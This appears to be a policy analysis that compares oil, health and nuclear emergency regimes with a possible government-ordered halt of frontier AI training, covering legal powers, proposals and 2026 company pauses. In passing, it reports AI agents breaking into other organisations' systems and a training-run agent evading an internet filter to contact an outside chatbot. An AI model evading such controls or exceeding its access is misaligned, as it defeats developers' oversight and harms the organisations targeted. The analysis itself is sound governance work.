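American law once provided for rationing and conservation plans that could have met the treaty's duty to restrain demand. The authority to carry them out expired in June 1985, and Congress repealed the provisions in 2000. In 1981 GAO had called the country's ability to manage such programmes "questionable". Four years later it reported that the United States was the only IEA member with neither the authority nor the intention to reduce demand by having the government allocate oil.

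When the United States relied on prices alone in the 1983 test, the energy department estimated that crude would have to rise from $38 to $98 a barrel within two months to cut American consumption by 2.4 million barrels a day. Other members objected that nobody could predict how consumers would react, and that such a large price increase would spread to their own economies. After the test, the department also listed direct savings. Industry might save 0.4 to 1.2 million barrels a day by switching fuels, and the federal government could save up to 50,000 barrels a day, about 2% of the cut required in the test, by using less energy itself.

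The administration defended its position by arguing that the price controls and allocation rules of the 1970s had discouraged domestic production and left some regions with too much fuel and others with too little. Most economists would agree. The weakness of its position was that officials had no compulsory measure to use if prices and publicity failed. Sweden planned to ration fuel almost immediately, while West Germany and the Netherlands would have tried persuasion first but could have imposed compulsory measures later.

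The US federal government still has no general power under the oil statute to restrain demand. Individual states have that power under their own laws, which vary, so the federal promise to cut oil consumption depends partly on state governors, who were not party to it.

### Europe's directive and Germany's hurried law

The European Union's Oil Stocks Directive of 2009 requires each member state to hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports or 61 days of consumption, whichever is greater, so even an oil exporter must hold some. Each state must also maintain a contingency plan and legal procedures for releasing stocks quickly and restricting consumption. The European Commission can take a government that neglects these duties to the EU's court, a power the IEA lacks. But the directive does not specify when a government must use its emergency powers, and Belgium took nearly eight months to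 approve its 2026 release.

Germany meets its stock obligation through an agency, the Erdölbevorratungsverband, which it set up in 1978. Companies that produce or import the main fuels in Germany must join and pay a fee on each tonne. The agency buys and owns the oil, and the economics ministry can order a release by regulation, without a new act of parliament. This makes a release more certain than it would be if companies owned the reserves.

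West Germany learned the value of standing emergency powers in 1973. Arab exporters announced oil production cuts on 17 October. Parliament passed a temporary Energy Security Act on 9 November, and the government banned most private driving on Sunday 25 November, 39 days after the exporters' announcement. A year later, West Germany replaced the act with a longer-lasting one.

This case also suggests that not everything must be ready beforehand, since a determined parliament passed the act in only 23 days. But every driver could see that fuel was getting scarce. Legislators asked to halt an AI training run might have to rely on a few specialists' interpretation of a test result, while the developer disputed it. Even 39 days would be a large part of a run that lasts three or four months.

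### Who controls quarantine

Joining the IHR does not give a government's officials new powers at home. When the United States accepted the IHR in 2006, it attached a reservation on federalism. Under it, the federal government would carry out the obligations within its own powers and pass the rest to the states "with a favorable recommendation".

The reservation reflects how American quarantine law works. Federal officials can detain people with certain diseases who arrive from abroad or cross state lines, but the states run most disease surveillance and decide on quarantine within their borders. In October 2014 New Jersey held Kaci Hickox, a nurse returning from the Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone, in a hospital tent for nearly three days, although she had no symptoms. Maine then tried to confine her to her home. On 31 October, a week after she landed, a judge refused to allow the confinement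 and required only monitoring. The federal government had also advised monitoring but had not stopped either state from going further.

Courts can also undo federal health measures. In April 2022 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the national mask requirement on planes and trains went beyond what the quarantine statute allowed. Officials stopped enforcing the requirement the same day.

Germany's handling of the 2024 IHR amendments shows how long ordinary ratification can take. Its constitution requires a law to approve them. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health, the cabinet adopted the bill on 16 July 2025, more than 13 months after governments had agreed the text and three days before the deadline for rejecting the amendments. The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, also had to consider the bill. Germany rejected the amendments, probably to give its legislature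 more time, and has since withdrawn the rejection. The delay did little harm because the older rules still applied, but a new AI treaty would have no older rules to fall back on.

### Who could stop a training run today

No major government appears to have a law written to stop frontier AI training. Officials would have to rely on powers created for other purposes, most of which apply when a developer releases a model. The table gives a rough judgement of each power. The speeds assume that the government has already decided to act.

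| Power | Does it reach training? | Speed | Could courts suspend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | No, mainly release in the EU | Probably weeks or months | Yes |
| US Defense Production Act | Disputed | Days | Yes |
| US emergency economic powers | Only where a foreign interest is involved | Same day | Yes |
| US export controls | Abroad, by cutting off new chips | Same day | Unlikely |
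| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | No | No halt power to use | Yes, including their reporting duties |
| Chinese licensing and informal orders | Formally release, in practice probably training too | Days | Very unlikely |
| White House accord | No binding power over training or release | No legal deadline | Nothing to suspend |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model on the EU market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market.

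A developer that intends to sell in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and it may learn this before training ends. The Commission can therefore know about a training run that it has no power to stop. A developer could challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision would stay in force unless the judges suspended it.

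In the United States, the main argument is about the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president give government contracts priority and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Some history supports a broad reading. Within weeks of the act's passage, the government used it to ban the construction of new places of entertainment, to save building materials. In 1942 officials had closed non-essential gold mines under a similar wartime power, and the Supreme Court later refused the owners compensation.

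Both measures saved scarce labour or materials for a war effort, whereas an AI halt would only stop the work. American courts have also grown sceptical of presidents who claim broad economic powers under old statutes. An order diverting chips to government defence work would fit the statute's text better than a ban on training, which courts would probably strike down unless Congress had clearly authorised it.

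A legally doubtful US halt could still delay an AI training run for weeks. President Truman seized the steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike. A judge blocked the seizure on 29 April, but an appeals court let it continue until the Supreme Court ruled against Truman on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure began. A halt to AI training could also end suddenly, leaving other governments bound by a halt that the United States had dropped.

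Emergency economic powers and export controls are faster but narrower. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. It is much better suited to blocking a foreign customer or investor than to stopping an American company from training a model at home. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests judges would read it strictly.

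The US Commerce Department can use export controls to stop shipments of new chips to foreign data centres on the day it writes to the manufacturer, as it did to Nvidia in August 2022. Congress has largely exempted export control decisions from ordinary court review. But the controls do not cover domestic training, and they cannot switch off chips that a foreign company already has.

American AI developers that agreed to halt training together could break antitrust law, a problem oil companies also faced. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may offer a solution, because it protects government-approved voluntary agreements. The Department of Energy notes that the president used this section in 1975 to bring oil companies into IEA planning, before the oil statute replaced it for that purpose. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials took about five months to put a similar agreement for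 medical supplies in place, so protection for AI developers that took as long to arrange would have to be in place before an emergency.

California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law lets an official halt a training run. California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from starting to train a model unless they could fully shut it down, but the governor vetoed it. Illinois has restricted how employers use AI in hiring since January 2026, but it is not established that the state can stop a training run.

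China's formal rules also concentrate on release. A company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, but the 2023 rules exempt research not offered to the public. Officials can go further than these rules through informal pressure. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. A lawsuit does not normally suspend an official order in China, so the government could probably halt a domestic training run faster than any Western government. That speed would not help foreign governments confirm that the run had stopped.

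The White House accord of 29 September 2026 gives officials no legal power. Six technology companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but according to the Associated Press the accord amounts to self-policing. A company that withdrew would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but the accord itself sets no penalty.

Before passing any new law, governments could work out what existing law already allows them to do. In 1982 the US Department of Justice wrote a legal opinion reviewing the president's powers in an oil emergency statute by statute, including the reserve, the antitrust defence and the Defense Production Act. No equivalent published opinion on an AI halt appears to exist. Writing one would cost little, and legislators could use it to see which powers were missing. If they then wrote a halt law, it could let the government order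 a short stop immediately and require a court to review the order within days, so that a developer would not have to wait 55 days for an answer.

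## Where the comparison with an AI halt holds and where it fails

A national law can let a government stop a training run on its own territory, but a joint halt also needs an international arrangement. Several writers on AI have looked to the WHO and the IAEA as models. None appears to have used the IEA's oil regime, although its treaty is the only one of the three that obliges governments to restrict their own economies in an emergency.

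### What AI proposals borrow

Most proposals that borrow from the WHO concern early reporting. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced a model that could exploit flaws in every major operating system, President Trump conceded that AI should have a "kill switch". In *Living Without an AI Kill Switch*, Woods (2026) replied that no such simple solution exists. She wants G20 governments to form expert groups that share information about AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats, even if the United States or China stays out. Her model is the IHR, which she says let countries report outbreaks "without fear of ostracism or reprisal". South Africa's treatment after it reported the Omicron variant suggests otherwise. Her groups could still give useful warnings, but they would have no power to stop a training run.

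*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) adapts the IHR's list of diseases that a state must report after a single case. The AI version lists three events: a model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) leaving the developer's systems, and a developer losing control of a model.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) borrows reporting deadlines from the IHR and a standard vocabulary for incidents from the IAEA, so that officials need not argue over terms during a crisis. It also proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their plans for given scenarios. A company might post a bond and lose it if it failed to act as promised.

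AI proposals that draw on nuclear institutions mostly borrow their inspections. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA and a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors work all the time, so their inspections are not a standby regime. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, however, includes both nuclear accident conventions among its models. It also recommends that governments be able to intervene together quickly, as in a health emergency, but warns that they cannot simply copy older institutions.

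Other proposals are national. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) suggests 24-hour phone lines for AI companies to report emergencies to a government agency, like those for reporting to the US nuclear regulator. *Taking control* (2023) proposes that governments build an emergency response system for AI and hold regular drills.

Proposals that would stop training rely more on chip technology and arms control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a critical size. The surprise inspections in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues follow the Chemical Weapons Convention. The published work therefore borrows reporting and inspection from the older regimes, but contains little about the emergency duties that most resemble a halt.

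### Building the means first

MIRI's main reason for building the means to halt first is that the infrastructure could take years. Barnett and Scher add that an Off Switch could have several levels, such as a short stop or a stop to only some activities. Governments that doubt the risk of human extinction might still want the lower levels to deal with terrorism or other security threats.

The London think tank Chatham House (2026) finds that lasting international rules usually follow a disaster. It advises preparing treaties beforehand, because governments in a crisis tend to use mechanisms that already exist. Chernobyl fits this account, because the IAEA already had voluntary reporting guidelines when governments drafted the two conventions.

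But an incident may be too small to persuade governments to limit training. Chatham House acknowledges that some crises change nothing. Four months after the attack on Hugging Face, governments had announced a US–China communication channel and a voluntary American accord, but no binding limit on training.

Critics of the nuclear comparison, for example in Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023), object that the technologies are too different. Belfield groups the main criticisms of an "IAEA for AI" into three: governments disagree about the risk, AI is intangible software, and the IAEA has itself failed. He replies to the last that most assessments find the agency successful. Its first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and governments extended them later.

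The objection about software applies much more strongly to a finished model, which somebody can copy onto a disk, than to a training run, which needs thousands of chips in a building with a large power supply. Disagreement about the risk is harder to answer because it affects both whether governments would build a halt system and whether they would use it.

Some advocates of a halt think preparing for one is not enough. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against merely keeping the option open, because the danger may not become clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain dangerous capabilities. This is a serious criticism, because any standby regime is useless if nobody recognises the emergency in time, and it is a reason to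 set the trigger early. Preparation would still be useful, because governments would need much of the same equipment and law for an immediate halt.

### Restraining a government's own companies

The older regimes were built mainly for harm from outside a country, such as a foreign embargo or a virus. Such harm could hurt any member, and a government could blame someone else for the burden of responding. In an AI halt, the governments with the most training to stop would be acting against their own companies, which might have broken no law.

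The IEA's treaty is the best precedent for such a sacrifice, because its compulsory cut in consumption applies even to members that have lost no oil. In health emergencies, governments have gone further without an international duty to do so, as when they closed their own schools and shops and restricted their airlines during COVID-19.

The record of the oil and health regimes is good evidence that governments will restrain their own economies when people feel threatened, but not that a treaty can make them do so earlier. No government has ever had to make the IEA's compulsory cut in oil consumption, and the United States let its federal rationing powers expire. Governments imposed travel bans, often against the WHO's advice, because their own voters were frightened.

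Millions of drivers and businesses would share the cost of a 7% cut in oil use, while the direct cost of an AI halt would fall on a few developers and their investors. Sending an order to five companies is easier than enforcing a driving ban, but those companies would lobby much harder. Mengesha points out that companies invest too little in preparing for emergencies when they bear the cost and everyone shares the benefit.

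A halt would be less expensive if people could continue to use existing models, as Scher and colleagues allow in their draft. This allowance is the closest AI equivalent to the IEA rule that lets members draw on spare reserves instead of cutting consumption. That benefit would disappear if the dangerous model had already been released, because governments would then have to restrict its use as well as further training.

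### Who gains from stopping

When the IEA's members release oil, every importer benefits from the lower price, including those outside the agency. Containing an outbreak also protects neighbouring countries. A halt to AI training, however, could leave one country stronger relative to another, even if both were safer. The leading country would give up the chance to extend its lead, while one that was behind could use the time to build chip factories.

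Barnett and Scher give a related reason why earlier treaties are imperfect analogies for their Off Switch. The technologies those treaties covered often had little short-term benefit, while AI could bring large economic and military gains well before work on it has to stop. This seems the most damaging difference, because a government would gain something it wanted from each month it delayed a halt.

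Governments have accepted unequal bargains before. The United States expected to give up oil in most supply disruptions, but it had also been a target of the embargo that led to the IEA. An AI agreement could also offer compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest giving member countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

Their main answer is that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so winning the race would be worthless. A government that believes this would have no reason to race, but one that thinks catastrophe very unlikely and military advantage very likely would still see a halt as a loss. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to one.

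Barnett and Scher consider having the United States stop first and use its lead to negotiate, since such a sacrifice would show that it took the danger seriously. If the American lead is about six months, negotiators would have to work almost as fast as they did after Chernobyl, on a treaty that demands far more. Barnett and Scher accept that with little or no lead, the United States would probably have to stop at the same time as China.

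Companies also worry about falling behind. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has proposed letting a developer lower its required safeguards if a competitor crosses a dangerous threshold without those safeguards. An oil company could share a cargo and recover the cost later, but a developer that loses its lead may not regain it.

### Evidence that comes before the harm

An oil shortage shows up in tanker movements and stock figures, and a laboratory can confirm a virus. But the case for a halt to AI training might rest on tests of a partly trained model that had harmed nobody. Its developer could dispute the results, and other governments might suspect a rival of exaggerating them.

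This difference is real but limited, because the existing regimes can also act before harm has fully occurred or been confirmed. The IEA's secretariat is allowed to count expected losses of oil, and the WHO declared the 2026 Ebola emergency based on a few confirmed cases and signs of many more.

Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify acting before AI causes harm: time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen its model, but not what the thief does with it.

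Under current laws, an event mostly counts as an incident only after it causes harm. Gomez and colleagues found that this is true of all four kinds of serious incident in the EU's AI Act, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights is a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The only kind of critical incident that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model using deception to escape its developer's controls.

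They also applied their own rules to ten incidents. Under those rules, five incidents warranted international coordination, two an alert, and three no international response. A case of strategic misbehaviour by an autonomous agent warranted only an alert, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin warranted no response. These results may be right for the individual incidents, but they show how hard it is to write a rule that catches early signs without also being triggered by every suspicious event.

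Smallpox is on the WHO's list of diseases to report at the first case because doctors had centuries of experience with it. Nobody has comparable experience of a model that could escape human control, so governments may disagree about where the danger begins. Uncertainty about that threshold can by itself prevent cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avoid a shared disaster by contributing enough money. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate.

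A fixed limit on computation would avoid some of this argument. Governments could also ask developers for forecasts. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the EU's code of practice requires developers to estimate when they might build models beyond the highest risk tier, which gives officials time to plan. Governments would need their own experts to check the companies' estimates.

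### Countries that stay out

An oil regime can still work when some countries stay out. China doesn't have the IEA's emergency duties, but an IEA release still adds oil to the market where China buys. Health regimes lose more when a country stays out, because an outbreak there may go unreported. The United States says it has left the WHO, although the WHO still considers it bound by the older IHR. Of the three organisations, only the IAEA has both the United States and China as full members without such a dispute.

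Scher and colleagues argue that an AI halt would not need every country to join at the start. They believe a coalition led by the United States and China would probably be enough, because the two countries lead in AI and have great influence over others. The coalition would keep AI chips and chip-making equipment from countries outside it. It would offer benefits to countries that joined and use sanctions or visa bans on those that resisted. If these measures failed, its members could disrupt a dangerous project directly.

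Most countries have too few chips to defeat a halt, which is a good answer to the objection that one small country could do so. The argument also depends on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and could not easily join a treaty led by Beijing. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The coalition would first have to find the chips. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* says no US agency can verify where the most powerful chips are. Monitoring only new production would miss existing chips, which might already be enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States to suspect each other of hiding chips, and therefore want inspectors to have continuing physical access.

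Better algorithms would weaken the chip controls over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would need only 10<sup>22</sup> after:

log(100) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

A run of that size would fall to the bottom of the range that the draft agreement monitors, and the few chips the agreement allows outside monitored sites could finish it within weeks. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, but monitoring what researchers discover would be more intrusive than counting chips, and far more intrusive than any emergency duty in the three older regimes.

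An incomplete halt could still be worthwhile if governments only wanted time to fix a known fault. If the United States and China stopped for six months and the nearest competitor was two years behind, they would keep most of their lead. A two-year lead would be useless for a halt meant to last decades. Having a coalition control chips is therefore a convincing plan for a short halt, but a long one would also depend on the research restrictions working.

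### Deciding when to restart

A stock release ends when members have delivered the oil, and the WHO's recommendations expire unless the Director-General renews them. Stopping a training run would not remove the danger that led to the halt, because developers would still have the chips, the data and a saved copy of the partly trained model. Governments would therefore need to agree on what had to change before training resumed.

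Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their restrictions. Researchers would need a record, built over years, of solving problems in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Lifting the restrictions would also require strong controls on misuse, a cautious development project under global monitoring, and a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence. These aims are reasonable, but no measurement would settle whether governments had met them, so restarting could be as political a decision as stopping.

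For smaller runs, those in the monitored range, the draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to give approval before training starts. If monitoring then reveals worrying behaviour, a technical body can order a pause until it considers the run safe. But the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. As written, the draft would apparently let either government block a pause of its own company's run, even though the other government could have refused to let that run start.

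Urgent changes to the limits also lapse after 30 days unless the two governments approve them. The IEA's founders chose the opposite rule for oil sharing, which goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. Their rule prevents a single government from blocking an emergency measure, but the United States and China would probably not accept a rule that let other countries overrule them.

Chips that need a valid licence to run would stop when it expired, and restarting them would require a renewal. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal for such chips by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on technical mechanisms, including enforcement built into hardware, that are not yet reliable enough for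 governments to use.

A workable compromise might be a short halt that expires automatically, followed by a longer one only if both governments agree. During the short halt, inspectors could examine the run that caused alarm and let clearly unrelated runs continue. This would make the first halt easier to agree on, though the developer might only need to wait for it to expire.

### The company pauses of 2026

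OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026 after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The companies decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a kind of training that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

| Company | What it stopped | Duration | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
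| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The same release |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks | It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
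| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | No end date announced | The announcement did not cover less capable models or use without tools |

*Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's summer pauses in training, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. The pauses show that a large developer can interrupt training for weeks and restart without ruining its business, which is evidence against the claim that stopping is technically impossible. But both companies released a major model within days of ending or announcing their pauses, so pausing part of their training did not stop new products.

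Judging when to restart proved difficult. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It is unclear whether this was the same run. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then announced its broader pause, which it said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards, a condition only OpenAI could assess. It is not established whether the pause has ended.

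Even the reason for the September pause was unclear to outsiders. OpenAI cited the incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. A foreign government deciding whether to match it would have wanted to know which account was right.

The companies' pauses are weak evidence of what states would do. A chief executive can order employees to stop and check that they have, whereas a president would have to trust a rival or inspect its data centres. The companies chose pauses that suited their own plans and could resume as soon as they felt too far behind. After embarrassing incidents, they also had commercial reasons to look careful. A joint halt would require governments to accept limits that others had helped to choose, and to keep to them even when breaking them looked advantageous.

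### Which features transfer

The features below are sorted by how well they would suit an AI halt. Most of those that transfer unchanged are inexpensive preparations that governments could begin without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

| Feature of the older regimes | Does it transfer? | Use in an AI halt |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points open at all hours | Yes | Duty officers who can send a short warning without clearance |
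| Legal powers passed beforehand | Yes | Authority to order a stop, with quick court review |
| Regular drills | Yes | Unannounced short stops at several developers |
| Terms for visiting experts | Yes | Immunity and confidentiality rules for incident investigators |
| Automatic trigger | With changes | A limit on computation and a short list of alarming test results |
| Duty to report accidents | With changes | Reports from companies as well as states, before any harm occurs |
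| Yearly check of oil reserves | With changes | A yearly check that each government can find its chips and deliver a stop order |
| Recommendations that expire | With changes | A short first halt, with agreed conditions for restarting |
| Experts who come by invitation | With changes | Permanent inspectors with a right of entry |
| Emergency stocks | No | No stored good can replace a decision to stop |
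| National timetables for delivery | No | A late stop may let a developer finish its model |
| Advice that states may ignore | No | One major developer could carry on |
| Tolerance of absent members | No | Every country with enough chips must take part or lose access to more |

The automatic trigger is the most debatable entry. IEA members never used theirs, but they could release stocks instead. Governments facing a dangerous training run would have no such substitute, so the IEA's experience does little to show that an AI agreement should leave the trigger out. An automatic trigger would also spare each government from having to propose stopping its own companies. However, the United States and China would probably insist on a veto, and the trigger would then halt training only when both already wanted to stop.
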